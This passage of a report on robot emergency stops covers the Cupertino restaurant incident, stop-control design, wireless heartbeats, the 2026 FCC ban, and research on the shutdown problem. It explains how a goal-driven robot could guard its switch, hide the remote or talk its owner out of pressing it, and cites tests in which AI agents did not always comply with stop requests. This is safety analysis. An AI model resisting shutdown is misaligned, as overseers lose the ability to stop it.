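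Carole Franklin of the American trade group A3 said in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and plans to publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part by early 2026. Mint later gave the same target. In June 2026, ISO was still consulting its committee members on the draft, so the date could slip. Automation World reported in 2025 that completion could take up to four years, which would mean 2029.

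Robot makers have a strong role in the work. Tech Briefs names Franklin, Kevin Reese of Agility and Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics as the leaders of the American delegation. Vicentini also co-wrote the study group's chapter on stability. These companies know the most about how walking robots fail, but they have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

In September, iXBT.com (2026) reported on another international standard, which will test how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. It measures performance, so a robot could do well on the stairs test without being able to stop safely partway up.

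The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, more than a year before ISO expects to finish its standard. Until then, a manufacturer selling a walking robot for use in a European factory has to either show through its own risk assessment that the robot can stop without falling on anyone, or keep people outside its fall zone.

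## Reaching the stop: buttons, remote controls and network shutdown

A robot's stop circuit protects people only if someone can reach and operate its control in time. In early 2026, a humanoid performing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, kept dancing while three employees held on to it and tried to switch it off.

### A dancing robot and a kicking robot

Ngo's *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (2026) places the incident a few weeks before the video spread in mid-March. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), citing the Mercury News, reports that an employee had accidentally selected a high-energy dance. A guest had also asked to have the robot closer to the table, and its hands hit the table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull it away, two more had to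 help, and it kept marching in place while they held it, according to Fox LA's *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant*. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that it carried on for another minute. Nobody was hurt.

Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. That is plausible, since the robot was performing a preprogrammed routine that someone had selected, but the staff still needed to stop it.

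Accounts differ on which control the staff used. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) reports that an employee repeatedly tried to shut the robot off through an app, while The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* describes staff fumbling with a remote control. The American Bazaar, citing TechCrunch, reports that the robot appears to be an X2 from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot. It adds that the robot may have a kill switch the staff did not know how to use.

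If the restaurant robot was an AgiBot X2, it had several off switches, but none was easy to use in a hurry. AgiBot's user manual puts the emergency stop on the handheld remote, a PlayStation 5 game controller. The user presses L1, R1 and Create together to remove the torque from every joint at once. Jacobs reports in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that one viewer asked why there was no big red button on the robot's back. The X2 does have a power button there, on the battery, but switching the robot off takes a short press followed by a five-second one, which is hard to do while the robot is dancing.

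The emergency stop would also have made the robot fall among the people holding it, because the X2 collapses when its joints lose torque. The X2 is 1.31 m tall and weighs about 35 kg, so by the earlier formula its fall would release about 225 J. Fox LA reports that the robot finally froze mid-move, which suggests that the staff ended the dance with an ordinary command.

Musk expected people to be able to overpower a 57 kg robot, but one employee struggled with a 35 kg one. The staff were presumably trying not to break the robot or push it into the diners, so this wasn't a fair test of strength. It does show that a robot's arms and legs can keep moving while someone holds it back.

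A few months later, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a performance at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) reports that the video shows the robot throwing a few punches, turning around and raising its leg with the boy standing within its reach. He doubled over but was not seriously hurt, and the park paused the show.

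The boy's mother complained that staff were slow to react. Quicker staff could have helped him sooner, but the kick takes a fraction of a second, which is too short for anyone to press a stop button. A barrier would have prevented the injury, and a protective stop that triggered when he came too close might have prevented it too. AgiBot recommends keeping everyone at least a metre away from the X2.

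A stop button would have been more useful at a school sports day in Xinjiang the month before. NDTV reports that a robot tripped, fell and began kicking at the performers around it. Someone with a remote could have stopped it after the first kick or two, and cutting the power is fairly safe when a robot is already on the ground.

### How far a robot travels before someone stops it

A person waiting for a signal can press a button about a quarter of a second after the signal appears. Someone who isn't expecting trouble takes longer, because they have to notice the danger, decide to act, find the control and operate it. Road engineers commonly allow drivers 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, even though a driver's foot is already close to the brake.

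If the robot brakes evenly once it receives the command, it travels

stopping distance = speed × human delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

If someone takes 1.5 seconds to press the stop button and the robot then decelerates at 2 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 m before the press and 0.25 m while braking, or 1.75 m in all. At 2.24 m/s, the speed on Musk's slide, it travels about 4.6 m.

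The table adds three other delays. The wall button is 3 m away, and the person walks to it at 1.6 m/s. The ten seconds for the app is an estimate of the time it takes to unlock a phone, open the app and find the right command.

| Control | Delay | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 2.24 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button already under the thumb of someone watching | 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 2.4 m |
| Button within reach | 1.5 s | 1.75 m | 4.6 m |
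| Wall button 3 m away | 3.4 s | 3.6 m | 8.8 m |
| Phone app | 10 s | 10 m | 24 m |

Pressing the stop button sooner shortens a robot's total stopping distance more than better brakes do. At 2.24 m/s with the button within reach, halving the human delay shortens it by 1.7 m, compared with 0.6 m for halving the braking distance.

All these delays apply only if the person does the right thing at once. The Haidilao staff grabbed the robot, which is a natural reaction, although AgiBot's manual prohibits intervening by hand while the robot is moving. A combination of three buttons is also easy to forget in a panic. The manual calls for training all operators in emergency response, and regular practice with the real control would probably shorten the delay. But a restaurant cannot train its customers, who may be the people closest to the robot.

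Manufacturers also want robots to stop without waiting for a person. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a system that uses sensor data to detect hazards and stops a humanoid when conditions are unsafe. The speed of the response then depends on sensors and software, so people still need a stop control for the cases the system misses.

### Where to put the control

The best place for a stop control depends on who is likely to need it. Someone trapped in a robot's arms needs a different control from someone watching across the room.

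| Control | Who can use it | Use while in contact with the robot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | anyone within arm's length | yes, with a free hand on the right side | a load or clothing covers it; reaching it means approaching the limbs |
| Wall button | anyone who knows where it is | rarely | it is too far away; its radio link to a mobile robot breaks |
| Hold-to-run control | the operator | yes, by letting go | the operator tapes it down or lets go too late |
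| Wireless pendant | whoever carries it | only for that person | flat battery, lost signal, pendant left in another room |
| Voice command | anyone within earshot | yes, even with both hands trapped | loud music, unclear speech, crashed software |
| Phone app | someone whose phone is connected | hardly | locked screen, lost connection, wrong menu |

A button on the body needs no radio and stays with the robot. Someone held from the front could press a button on the chest, but a person approaching would have to reach between the arms. The Haidilao robot wore an apron that would have covered a chest button. A button on the back is safer to approach but out of reach for someone the robot is holding. Fitting both buttons would handle both cases but lead to more accidental presses.

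A robot may also move after someone presses the stop button. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of its four-legged RBQ robot to allow up to about a metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. The button on the robot's rear makes the joints resist movement, so the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors, but the legs don't lock, so the robot can slide or roll.

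A wall button works well for a fixed arm because a cable can connect the two. For a mobile robot, the button has to send its signal by radio. Its main remaining advantage is that everyone knows where to find it, which matters in a restaurant where a new employee may not know who has the remote.

A hold-to-run control lets the robot move only while someone keeps pressing it. The operator doesn't have to search for a button in an emergency, and the robot also stops if they faint or drop the control. If the restaurant's fast dance had required an employee to hold a button, letting go would have ended it. The switch used for teaching industrial arms also stops the arm when squeezed hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. However, each robot needs an attentive operator, which is reasonable for a two-minute show but defeats the purpose of a robot meant to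 work alone.

An operator can keep a pendant, or handheld remote, in a pocket. The X2's controller runs for about five hours and takes three to four hours to recharge, so an eight-hour shift needs a second one. AgiBot warns that a low controller battery can prevent the robot from changing modes normally and cause it to tip over. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* describes a robot that comes with both a stop button and a remote stop. It tells users to keep the stop within reach during first tests and to check that the stop halts the robot before driving it.

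Voice is the only control in the table that works for someone whose hands are trapped and who isn't carrying anything, but it also requires the most software. On the X2, commands from the remote take priority over the app, and the app over voice. That order makes sense for ordinary commands but not for an emergency stop, because an operator who is still steering the robot could override a bystander's shout. A robot that obeys every "stop" will sometimes halt because of a conversation or a song, so voice works better alongside a button than in place of one.

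### The wireless heartbeat

A normally closed stop circuit halts the machine if its wire is cut, but a wireless remote that transmits only when pressed gives no warning if its battery is dead.

Designers use a heartbeat to make a robot stop when it loses contact with its remote. The heartbeat is a short message that the remote sends regularly, for example every 50 milliseconds, to confirm that the link works and nobody has pressed stop. Each message restarts a timer in the robot, and the robot stops if the timer runs out before the next message arrives. A flat battery, a broken antenna or too great a distance therefore stops the robot, just as pressing the button does. Each message also contains a changing number and an identifying code, so the robot can reject an old copy or a message from another robot's remote.

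When someone presses the button, the remote immediately sends a stop message. If the message doesn't get through, the robot keeps going until the timeout expires. The delay is longest when the link fails just as the person presses the button.

A short timeout limits this delay, but it also stops the robot whenever a few messages go missing. Suppose the link loses 1% of messages at random and the robot stops after *n* losses in a row. The remote sends 576,000 messages in an eight-hour shift, so the number of false stops is about

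false stops per shift ≈ 576,000 × 0.01ⁿ

| Timeout | Lost messages in a row | False stops per shift | Extra travel at 1 m/s | Extra travel at 2.24 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 | 58 | 0.10 m | 0.22 m |
| 0.15 s | 3 | about one every two shifts | 0.15 m | 0.34 m |
| 0.2 s | 4 | about one every 170 shifts | 0.20 m | 0.45 m |
| 1 s | 20 | practically none | 1.0 m | 2.2 m |

Real radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, for instance when a person or a metal shelf blocks the signal, so 0.2 seconds is a less obvious choice than it appears from this calculation. If ten interruptions of 0.3 seconds occur in a shift, each of the three shorter timeouts causes ten more false stops. The designer therefore has to measure how long interruptions last in the building where the robot will work.

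False stops can create hazards. Workers who have to restart a robot many times a day are tempted to bypass the function that stops it, and a two-legged robot can fall, as Digit did when it lost communication. A robot could instead respond in stages, slowing down after 0.2 seconds without a message and beginning a controlled stop after one second. This avoids most interruptions, but it leaves the robot moving for longer when the remote has really failed.

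A heartbeat signal shows that the remote is working but doesn't show that anyone is watching the robot. A pendant forgotten in a drawer within range keeps sending its messages. A hold-to-run control on the same link checks both, because the messages stop when the operator lets go.

### Stopping a fleet over the network

A company with hundreds of robots may want to stop all of them at once, for example after a bad software update. An employee who needs a minute to reach and stop each robot would take more than eight hours to stop 500. A network command could reach every connected robot within seconds.

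A simultaneous stop can also cause many accidents. If 10,000 two-legged robots receive a command to cut their power and half of them are on their feet, about 5,000 fall. If those 5,000 instead make a controlled stop that fails once in 1,000 times, about five fall. Even robots that stop upright may block a fire exit, leave a patient halfway out of bed or drop what they are carrying. A company can reduce these dangers by sending robots to a safe place first or stopping them in groups, if the fault leaves enough time. If the robots are already attacking people or wrecking equipment, the delay may do more harm than the falls.

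The command also fails to reach robots that are offline. Requiring a regular heartbeat signal from the company's server would stop these too, but then a network failure would halt the whole fleet. A compromise is to use a longer timeout, such as requiring each robot to get fresh permission once a day. An hour's outage would then have no effect, but a robot that lost its connection could keep working for up to 24 hours. That is far too slow for an emergency, so people near the robot still need a stop that works without the network.

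An intruder who gains control of the network shutdown can halt the robots in a warehouse or hospital. If the same connection carries movement commands and software updates, the intruder may also be able to move the robots or disable their response to the stop command. A designer can limit the damage by giving the shutdown its own channel that can only stop robots, and by requiring someone on site to restart them. The company can also require two people to approve a fleet-wide stop, which makes misuse harder but slows the response to an emergency.

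The stop button on the robot should work even if an intruder controls the main computer. If the button's signal goes through that computer, it gives little protection against a hack.

### The US restrictions of July 2026

A manufacturer that can update or stop its robots remotely keeps some control over them after the sale, and a government may be able to make it use that control. This is one of the US government's concerns about foreign robots. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises wireless devices for sale in the United States, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots.

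In its security assessment, the government argues that foreign actors could use networked robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots", according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. It cites a flaw that exposed thousands of household devices to remote access and another that let outsiders take over certain humanoids. It also warns that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws. These flaws support the concern about weak security, but they do not show that a foreign government has used a manufacturer's access to stop or misuse robots in American homes or workplaces.

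The other argument is economic. China has about 85% of the world market for humanoids, according to the Associated Press report *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here’s why* (2026). The US government fears that another country could cut off supplies of robots and parts. China's embassy in Washington told the United States to "stop smearing Chinese companies", according to *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

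According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, the ban covers mobile ground robots from any foreign country if they weigh more than 4.4 lb (2 kg), sense their surroundings, run software and have a network connection. That includes most new robot vacuum cleaners, as well as the Chinese humanoids and robot dogs featured in headlines. Fixed industrial arms, medical robots and road vehicles are exempt. The defence department can exempt other robots that it considers safe, and Reuters' sources expected the FCC to spare many non-Chinese suppliers.

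The ban only partly solves the kill-switch problem. Americans can keep using the foreign robots they already own and buy models that the FCC approved earlier, so any remote access built into those machines remains. Haidilao's restaurant in Cupertino, for example, can keep its dancing robot, and its staff still need to know how to turn it off. The FCC can revoke earlier approvals, but that would stop sales without removing the access from robots already in people's homes. American-made robots may also have flaws that let intruders in, and the ban doesn't require any robot to have a stop button that works offline.

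## When the robot has a reason to keep its switch from being used

The stop controls described so far work only if the robot does not interfere with them. A conventional industrial arm never does, because its program contains nothing about people or buttons. A robot whose AI plans its own actions may interfere, because it usually achieves less of its goal if someone switches it off. Its planning program may therefore favour actions that keep people away from the switch.

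### Why having a goal is enough

Suppose a restaurant robot's goal is to clear as many tables as possible. It would clear ten if it ran all evening and four if someone switched it off early. If the chance of an early stop is 50%, it would clear seven on average. Guarding its switch would take as long as clearing one table but would cut the chance of an early stop to 10%. The average would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 tables, so a program that picks the plan with the highest average would guard the switch.

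A robot can have a reason to keep its switch from being used without fearing death or bearing the staff any malice. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defines the task as designing a machine that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Causing the press is a failure because a robot that prefers to be off does no work. In this literature, "prefers" describes only how a machine chooses, not what it feels.

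*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that supports a similar conclusion by counting options. A machine that is off stays off, while a running machine can still reach many other outcomes. If a goal is equally likely to rank seven possible outcomes in any order, and one of them is being off, there is only a one-in-seven chance that it ranks being off first.

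However, training does not choose a robot's goals at random. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* to a related theorem, which treats every goal that fits a machine's training as equally likely. He argues that AI models apply what they have learned to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The counting argument therefore shows that many possible goals give a robot a reason to avoid shutdown, but not how often real robots will have such goals.

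In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current AI models as software agents rather than robots. The models obeyed most requests to stop, but none obeyed every one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its switch alone. In their model, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

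Suppose the robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. This is worth +10 to the owner if the papers are rubbish and −10 if they matter, and the robot puts the probability of rubbish at 0.6. Its three options are worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to an owner who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the owner stops the robot exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot does better by deferring whenever the person always judges correctly and the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

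People make mistakes, though. If the owner errs with probability *p*, they sometimes save rubbish and sometimes let the robot throw out a passport:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10 = 6 − 10*p*

This falls below 2, the value of acting, when *p* exceeds 40%. The robot then does better by ignoring the owner or disabling the switch.

The 40% limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, which follows from the payoffs. If the robot thinks its action has probability *q* of being good, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (*q* − *p*). When *q* is at least one half, deferring is better only if *p* is less than 1 − *q*, so the robot defers only to people it expects to be wrong less often than itself.

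| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Robot acts if the person's error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last row contains the main objection to the approach. By its own calculation, a robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and loses something if the person ever errs. This is true even if the robot is wrong about the goal. A designer who gives a robot a fixed goal, such as clearing tables, builds in that certainty.

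Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too much doubt about its owner's wishes is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is very large for a household robot. Their model also assumes that the robot learns what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. If it has other sources of information, the robot may do better by disabling the switch, finding out more, and then deciding for itself.

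They give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. That is sensible for a car, but an emergency stop has to work for whoever presses it. A robot that is 95% confident its action is right would override anyone it expects to be wrong more than one time in twenty, possibly including a child or a confused patient whose arm it is holding.

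Later papers made the model more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people judge imperfectly, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The middle rows of the table show that uncertainty alone is not enough.

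*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers a robot that knows things the person does not. For example, a robot that has seen smoke in the next room may expect its owner to stop it for the wrong reason. Surprisingly, more communication makes the robot defer less in some versions of this game.

### Removing the incentive

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed making a robot indifferent to its switch. Their method, utility indifference, adds a bonus to the robot's score that exactly offsets what it loses when someone switches it off. The restaurant robot clears six fewer tables if it has to stop early, so the designer credits it with six. It then scores ten whether or not anyone presses the button, so guarding the switch would only waste time.

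The main difficulty with making a robot indifferent to being switched off is that it then has no reason to keep the switch working. If the button's wire comes loose, the robot gains nothing by reporting it. If a route that saves a few seconds leads out of range of the remote, the robot will still take it.

Thornley (2025) adds in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that robots built on this principle behave as if nobody will ever switch them off. The restaurant robot might start taking the dishwasher apart for cleaning five minutes before closing, when the staff will almost certainly stop it halfway.

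A larger bonus would make the robot score best when it is off. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), such a machine shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. If only a person can press the button, the robot might misbehave to get them to press it.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied what a robot learns from interruptions. If workers stop a warehouse robot whenever it rolls towards the loading dock, a learning program that simply adds up its rewards will earn less reward near those workers and may learn to avoid them.

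Orseau and Armstrong's approach, safe interruptibility, treats an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour and not as part of its task. Off-policy learning methods rate each action by the best that could follow it instead of by what the robot did next. If there are limits on how often people interrupt, a robot using these methods learns the same behaviour as it would without interruptions. The limits are needed because if workers always stop the robot at the dock door, it can't learn what lies beyond it.

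This protects the learning process but not the switch. A robot that has finished learning, knows about its switch and plans ahead can still work out that it will clear more tables if nobody presses the switch. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the two lines of work complementary.

### Thornley's theorems and his proposal

In a 2024 paper, Thornley proves three theorems about why the problem is hard. The theorems apply to machines whose preferences meet a few conditions that seem harmless. One is that a machine that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

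1. A machine that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press. One that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
2. A machine that distinguishes good results from bad ones will usually have such a preference. Thornley's example is a machine that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the machine can lack a preference in at most six of them.
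3. The more patient a machine is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. One that would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will sacrifice all 50 to avoid a shutdown in between.

Thornley objects to training the robot to dislike tampering with its button, because nobody could be sure how far the dislike extends or how strong it is. A robot that has learned not to cover its button may not have learned to leave the remote control alone, and a big enough reward might outweigh the dislike. He also considers making robots impatient. Impatient robots would give up less to protect the button, but they would be worse at any job that takes time.

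Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the information a request to stop gives the machine. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than drop it, but drops it when asked. A request to stop is a sign that something may be going badly wrong, so a machine that cares about people's wishes likewise has a reason to comply.

This is a good reply for such a machine, but it again requires the machine to trust the person's judgement, as in the off-switch game. Thorstad also considers machines that are about to cause a catastrophe, when the reason for stopping is overwhelming. A household robot has to stop even when only a bruised wrist is at stake, or when its owner gives no reason.

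Thornley proposes training machines to have no preference about when they shut down. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. A restaurant robot trained this way would prefer clearing ten tables to nine in a full evening, and four to three in a short one. But it would have no preference between any short evening and any full one, however many tables it cleared in each.

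Together with some further conditions, this makes the robot ignore how its actions change the chance of a shutdown. In the earlier example, a robot that guards its switch clears nine tables instead of ten in a full evening, and three instead of four in a short one. It does worse either way, so it leaves the switch alone, even though guarding it would raise the average from 7 tables to 8.4.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a test of this on two small language models. They answered questions in which they could spend effort to make it more likely that a shutdown would come later. In one question, doing so raised a model's expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowered its score by one point no matter when the shutdown came. Training cut the average probability of choosing this option from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. These results are encouraging for an early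 test, but the models were only answering multiple-choice questions, and a robot's stop button that worked only three times out of four would be unacceptable.

The main drawback of the proposal is recklessness. Thornley gives the example of a machine that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and that earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals, so honest work brings in $100 on average and theft brings in $3. The machine steals anyway, because theft brings in a dollar more than honest work whether or not someone shuts it down.

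Thornley answers that the damage is limited because the machine still lets people switch it off. That is less reassuring for a robot, which could swing its arm too fast near people to save time, even though someone is sure to stop it after it first hits someone.

Thorstad adds that such machines carry a "safety tax", since they pass up gains they could get by running longer, even when doing so would be harmless. Another variant, from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), combines the off-switch game's uncertainty with gaps in the machine's preferences like those in Thornley's proposal. It treats the shutdown instruction as separate from the task, so the robot's preferences about one do not depend on the other.

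### A stop path the AI cannot command

Engineers don't have to wait for the theory. They can build the stop so that it works whatever the AI's goal is, by keeping the AI out of the circuit:

- The button and the remote's receiver connect to a safety controller with its own processor, which cuts the motors' torque and closes the brakes.
- The AI's computer can ask this controller for a stop, but nothing it sends can delay, cancel or reset one.
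- Changing the controller's program requires a cable and a key at the robot itself, so neither the AI nor an intruder on its network can rewrite it.
- After a stop, only a person can reset the robot by hand.

According to Thornley's 2024 paper, people can shut a machine down whenever they want if its button always works, the button stays under their control, and the machine always responds to it. A separate circuit ensures that the machine responds. It also helps keep the button working, because the AI cannot disable the circuit through software, though a robot with hands might still damage it.

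The circuit does little to keep the button under people's control. A robot can block a button on its back by standing against a wall, or it can hold the arm of the person reaching for it. It might put the remote away in a drawer while tidying up, without intending to avoid a stop. A robot that talks could also persuade its owner that there is no need to press the button.

A hold-to-run control reverses the situation, because a robot that keeps people away from the control stops itself. A remote with a heartbeat signal has some of the same effect, because a robot that moves out of range also stops. As described earlier, the hold-to-run control requires constant attention, and the heartbeat remote can cause false stops.

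The circuit also can't undo what the robot did before someone pressed the button. The robot may already have kicked a child or left a pan on a lit stove. If it has a network connection, it may also have placed orders or sent instructions to other machines, which keep running after the robot stops.

Two-legged robots complicate this further, because they need a working balance program for about two seconds to make a controlled stop. If the learned program that normally walks the robot also brings it to a halt, the AI still commands the motors after someone has pressed the button. A fixed deadline in the safety controller limits the AI's remaining control to a few seconds. A better but more expensive solution is to give the safety controller a simple, conventional crouching program that takes over the joints as soon as the stop signal arrives.

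### What Musk promised for Optimus

Musk has promised a stop of this general kind for Optimus. In the 2022 TED interview, he described a chip that nobody could update remotely. He presented a prototype of the robot at Tesla's AI Day on 30 September 2022, according to The Vibes' *No Terminator* (2022). In a comment under an essay by Marcus, a reader recalls Musk saying in the question session that Tesla would build in local safeguards for turning the robot off that nobody could reach through the internet. This account is second-hand but fits the interview. A year later, Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot’s AI progress* (2023) carried a headline about a further pledge of convenient switch-off mechanisms.

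These statements address remote access, which is a real danger, but they don't establish whether the AI could interfere with the stop. A local stop command can still pass through the robot's main computer. The AI remains in the path if the chip detects "stop" and sends the AI a message to halt, but not if the chip directly cuts the motor drives' torque. None of these accounts describes the circuit, so Musk's promise is compatible with either design.

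### Nvidia's Halos and safety systems that use AI

The most capable automatic systems for stopping a robot use learned perception, which is AI trained on examples to recognise people in camera images. Safety then depends again on the kind of software that the separate stop path was supposed to exclude.

NVIDIA (2026) announced such a system on 22 June, Halos for Robotics, which it advertises as one that "unifies AI compute and safety". Its hardware, IGX Thor, combines an AI computer with safety functions, which are run by a software layer called Halos Core. Another part uses cameras around the workplace and AI agents to control how robots behave. Agility Robotics is the first humanoid maker to adopt parts of Halos, for the system that detects people near its Digit robot.

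Amit Goel, a senior director at Nvidia, told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". This makes practical sense because a simple scanner stops the robot for anything close, while a system that can tell boxes from people, as Digit needs to, stops it less often.

The closer the two systems are, however, the more easily one fault can disable both. Suppose Digit meets people 200 times in a shift and its detector misses one person in 1,000, or one every five shifts. If a second detector is equally good and fully independent, both will miss the same person only once in 5,000 shifts. But if 5% of the misses come from a shared cause, such as a dirty lens or an overheated processor, both will miss the same person about once in 100 shifts.

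A mistake by the AI that plans the work is also less dangerous if that AI can only make the safety system stricter, for instance by reporting that a person may be behind a shelf. The mistake then wastes some working time. If the AI can also relax the safety system, for instance by reporting that the shape ahead is just a box, a mistake can cancel a stop that would have saved someone.

If a robot keeps learning on the job and every stop reduces its reward, it may come to favour places where the detector works badly, such as a dim aisle, simply because it gets more done there. Keeping the safety system's settings out of the AI's reach would not prevent this distortion, which Orseau and Armstrong's learning methods are meant to remove.

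Halos can still make robots safer if it adds to conventional protection instead of replacing it. The learned detector could slow the robot early and trigger most stops, while a simple distance scanner and the emergency stop button could still stop the motors independently of it. The announcement doesn't specify how a manufacturer should divide these tasks.

Certification is also unfinished. NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection laboratory that prepares products for outside certifiers, and Agility will use it to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before a third party makes the final assessment. In the same Wall Street Journal article, carried by Mint, Fort Robotics chief executive Samuel Reeves said that information about a person's position and pose must be reliable enough for a robot to base safety decisions on it. The outside assessment will have to establish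 whether Digit's information is that reliable.

### What a small, weak body adds

Limiting a robot's size and strength helps with problems that a stop circuit doesn't solve. A person can turn a small robot around to reach its button, pull a hand free from a weak grip, or carry the machine into a closet, regardless of what the AI is trying to achieve.

Weakness also reduces the robot's incentive to resist, because resistance is less likely to work. In the restaurant example, an early stop costs the robot six tables and guarding the switch takes the time of one. Guarding therefore pays only if

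reduction in the chance of a stop × 6 tables > 1 table

A strong robot that cuts its chance of being switched off from 50% to 10% gains an average of 2.4 tables and loses one. A weak robot might cut the chance only to 45%, because the staff can push it aside. It then gains 0.3 tables and still loses one, so a program that maximises tables would leave the switch alone. Limiting the robot's strength therefore makes cooperation the better plan even if its goal is badly chosen. It does not reduce the incentive to hide the remote or mislead the owner, because neither takes strength.

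This advantage shrinks when there are many robots. With the friction figures used earlier, one 30 kg robot can push with about 180 N, but three together can push with about 530 N, more than a single 80 kg humanoid. One person can press only one button at a time. If all the robots run the same software, a fault or a badly chosen goal is likely to affect them all at once. A group therefore needs a shared stop as well as individual buttons.

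The body's size matters even less if the AI runs somewhere else. Many robots could get their plans from a program in a data centre, and cutting one robot's power would leave that program running. It could keep controlling other robots or act through the internet. Thornley warns that software agents able to copy themselves to other servers would be a concern even without a robot body. Whoever controls the servers would have to stop such a program, because nobody in the room with the robot can.

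Small robots may be more likely to depend on remote computers, because they have little room for a powerful processor and the battery to run it. The owner can easily overpower such a robot but can't reach the computer running its AI. If the robot has no plans stored on board to fall back on and halts safely when the connection drops, the owner can stop it by unplugging the Wi-Fi router, though this doesn't stop the remote program that was directing it.

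## Testing limits and stops

A robot's weight can be checked with a scale, but it takes specialised tests to find out how far the robot travels after a stop command, how hard it hits, and whether its stop circuit still works with a fault. Standards describe such tests for industrial arms, but engineers are still working out how to test a robot that has to keep its balance while it stops.

### Stopping time and distance

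Speed and separation monitoring works only if the designer knows how long the robot takes to stop. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-1, therefore has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Manufacturers typically test an arm one joint at a time:

1. The tester fixes a known load to the hand and sets how far the arm reaches out.
2. The joint speeds up to a chosen value, and a signal triggers the stop.
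3. An instrument records the joint's position from the moment of the signal until the arm is still, so the result includes the delay in the relay and the drive.
4. The tester repeats this at other speeds, loads and extensions, often a third, two-thirds and all of each maximum. That makes 27 combinations for each joint and each type of stop.

Suppose the base joint of an arm turns at angular speed ω. The arm and its load have a moment of inertia *I*, and the brake produces a torque *T*. The joint then turns through

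stopping angle = ω × reaction time + *I* × ω² / (2*T*)

The table uses a reaction time of 0.1 s and a braking torque of 150 N·m. The arm's own inertia is 8 kg·m² when stretched out and 3 kg·m² when folded, and the load adds its mass times the square of the reach.

| Joint speed | Load | Reach | Hand travels before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 radians per second | 10 kg | 1.2 m | 38 cm |
| 1.5 radians per second | none | 1.2 m | 25 cm |
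| 0.75 radians per second | 10 kg | 1.2 m | 14 cm |
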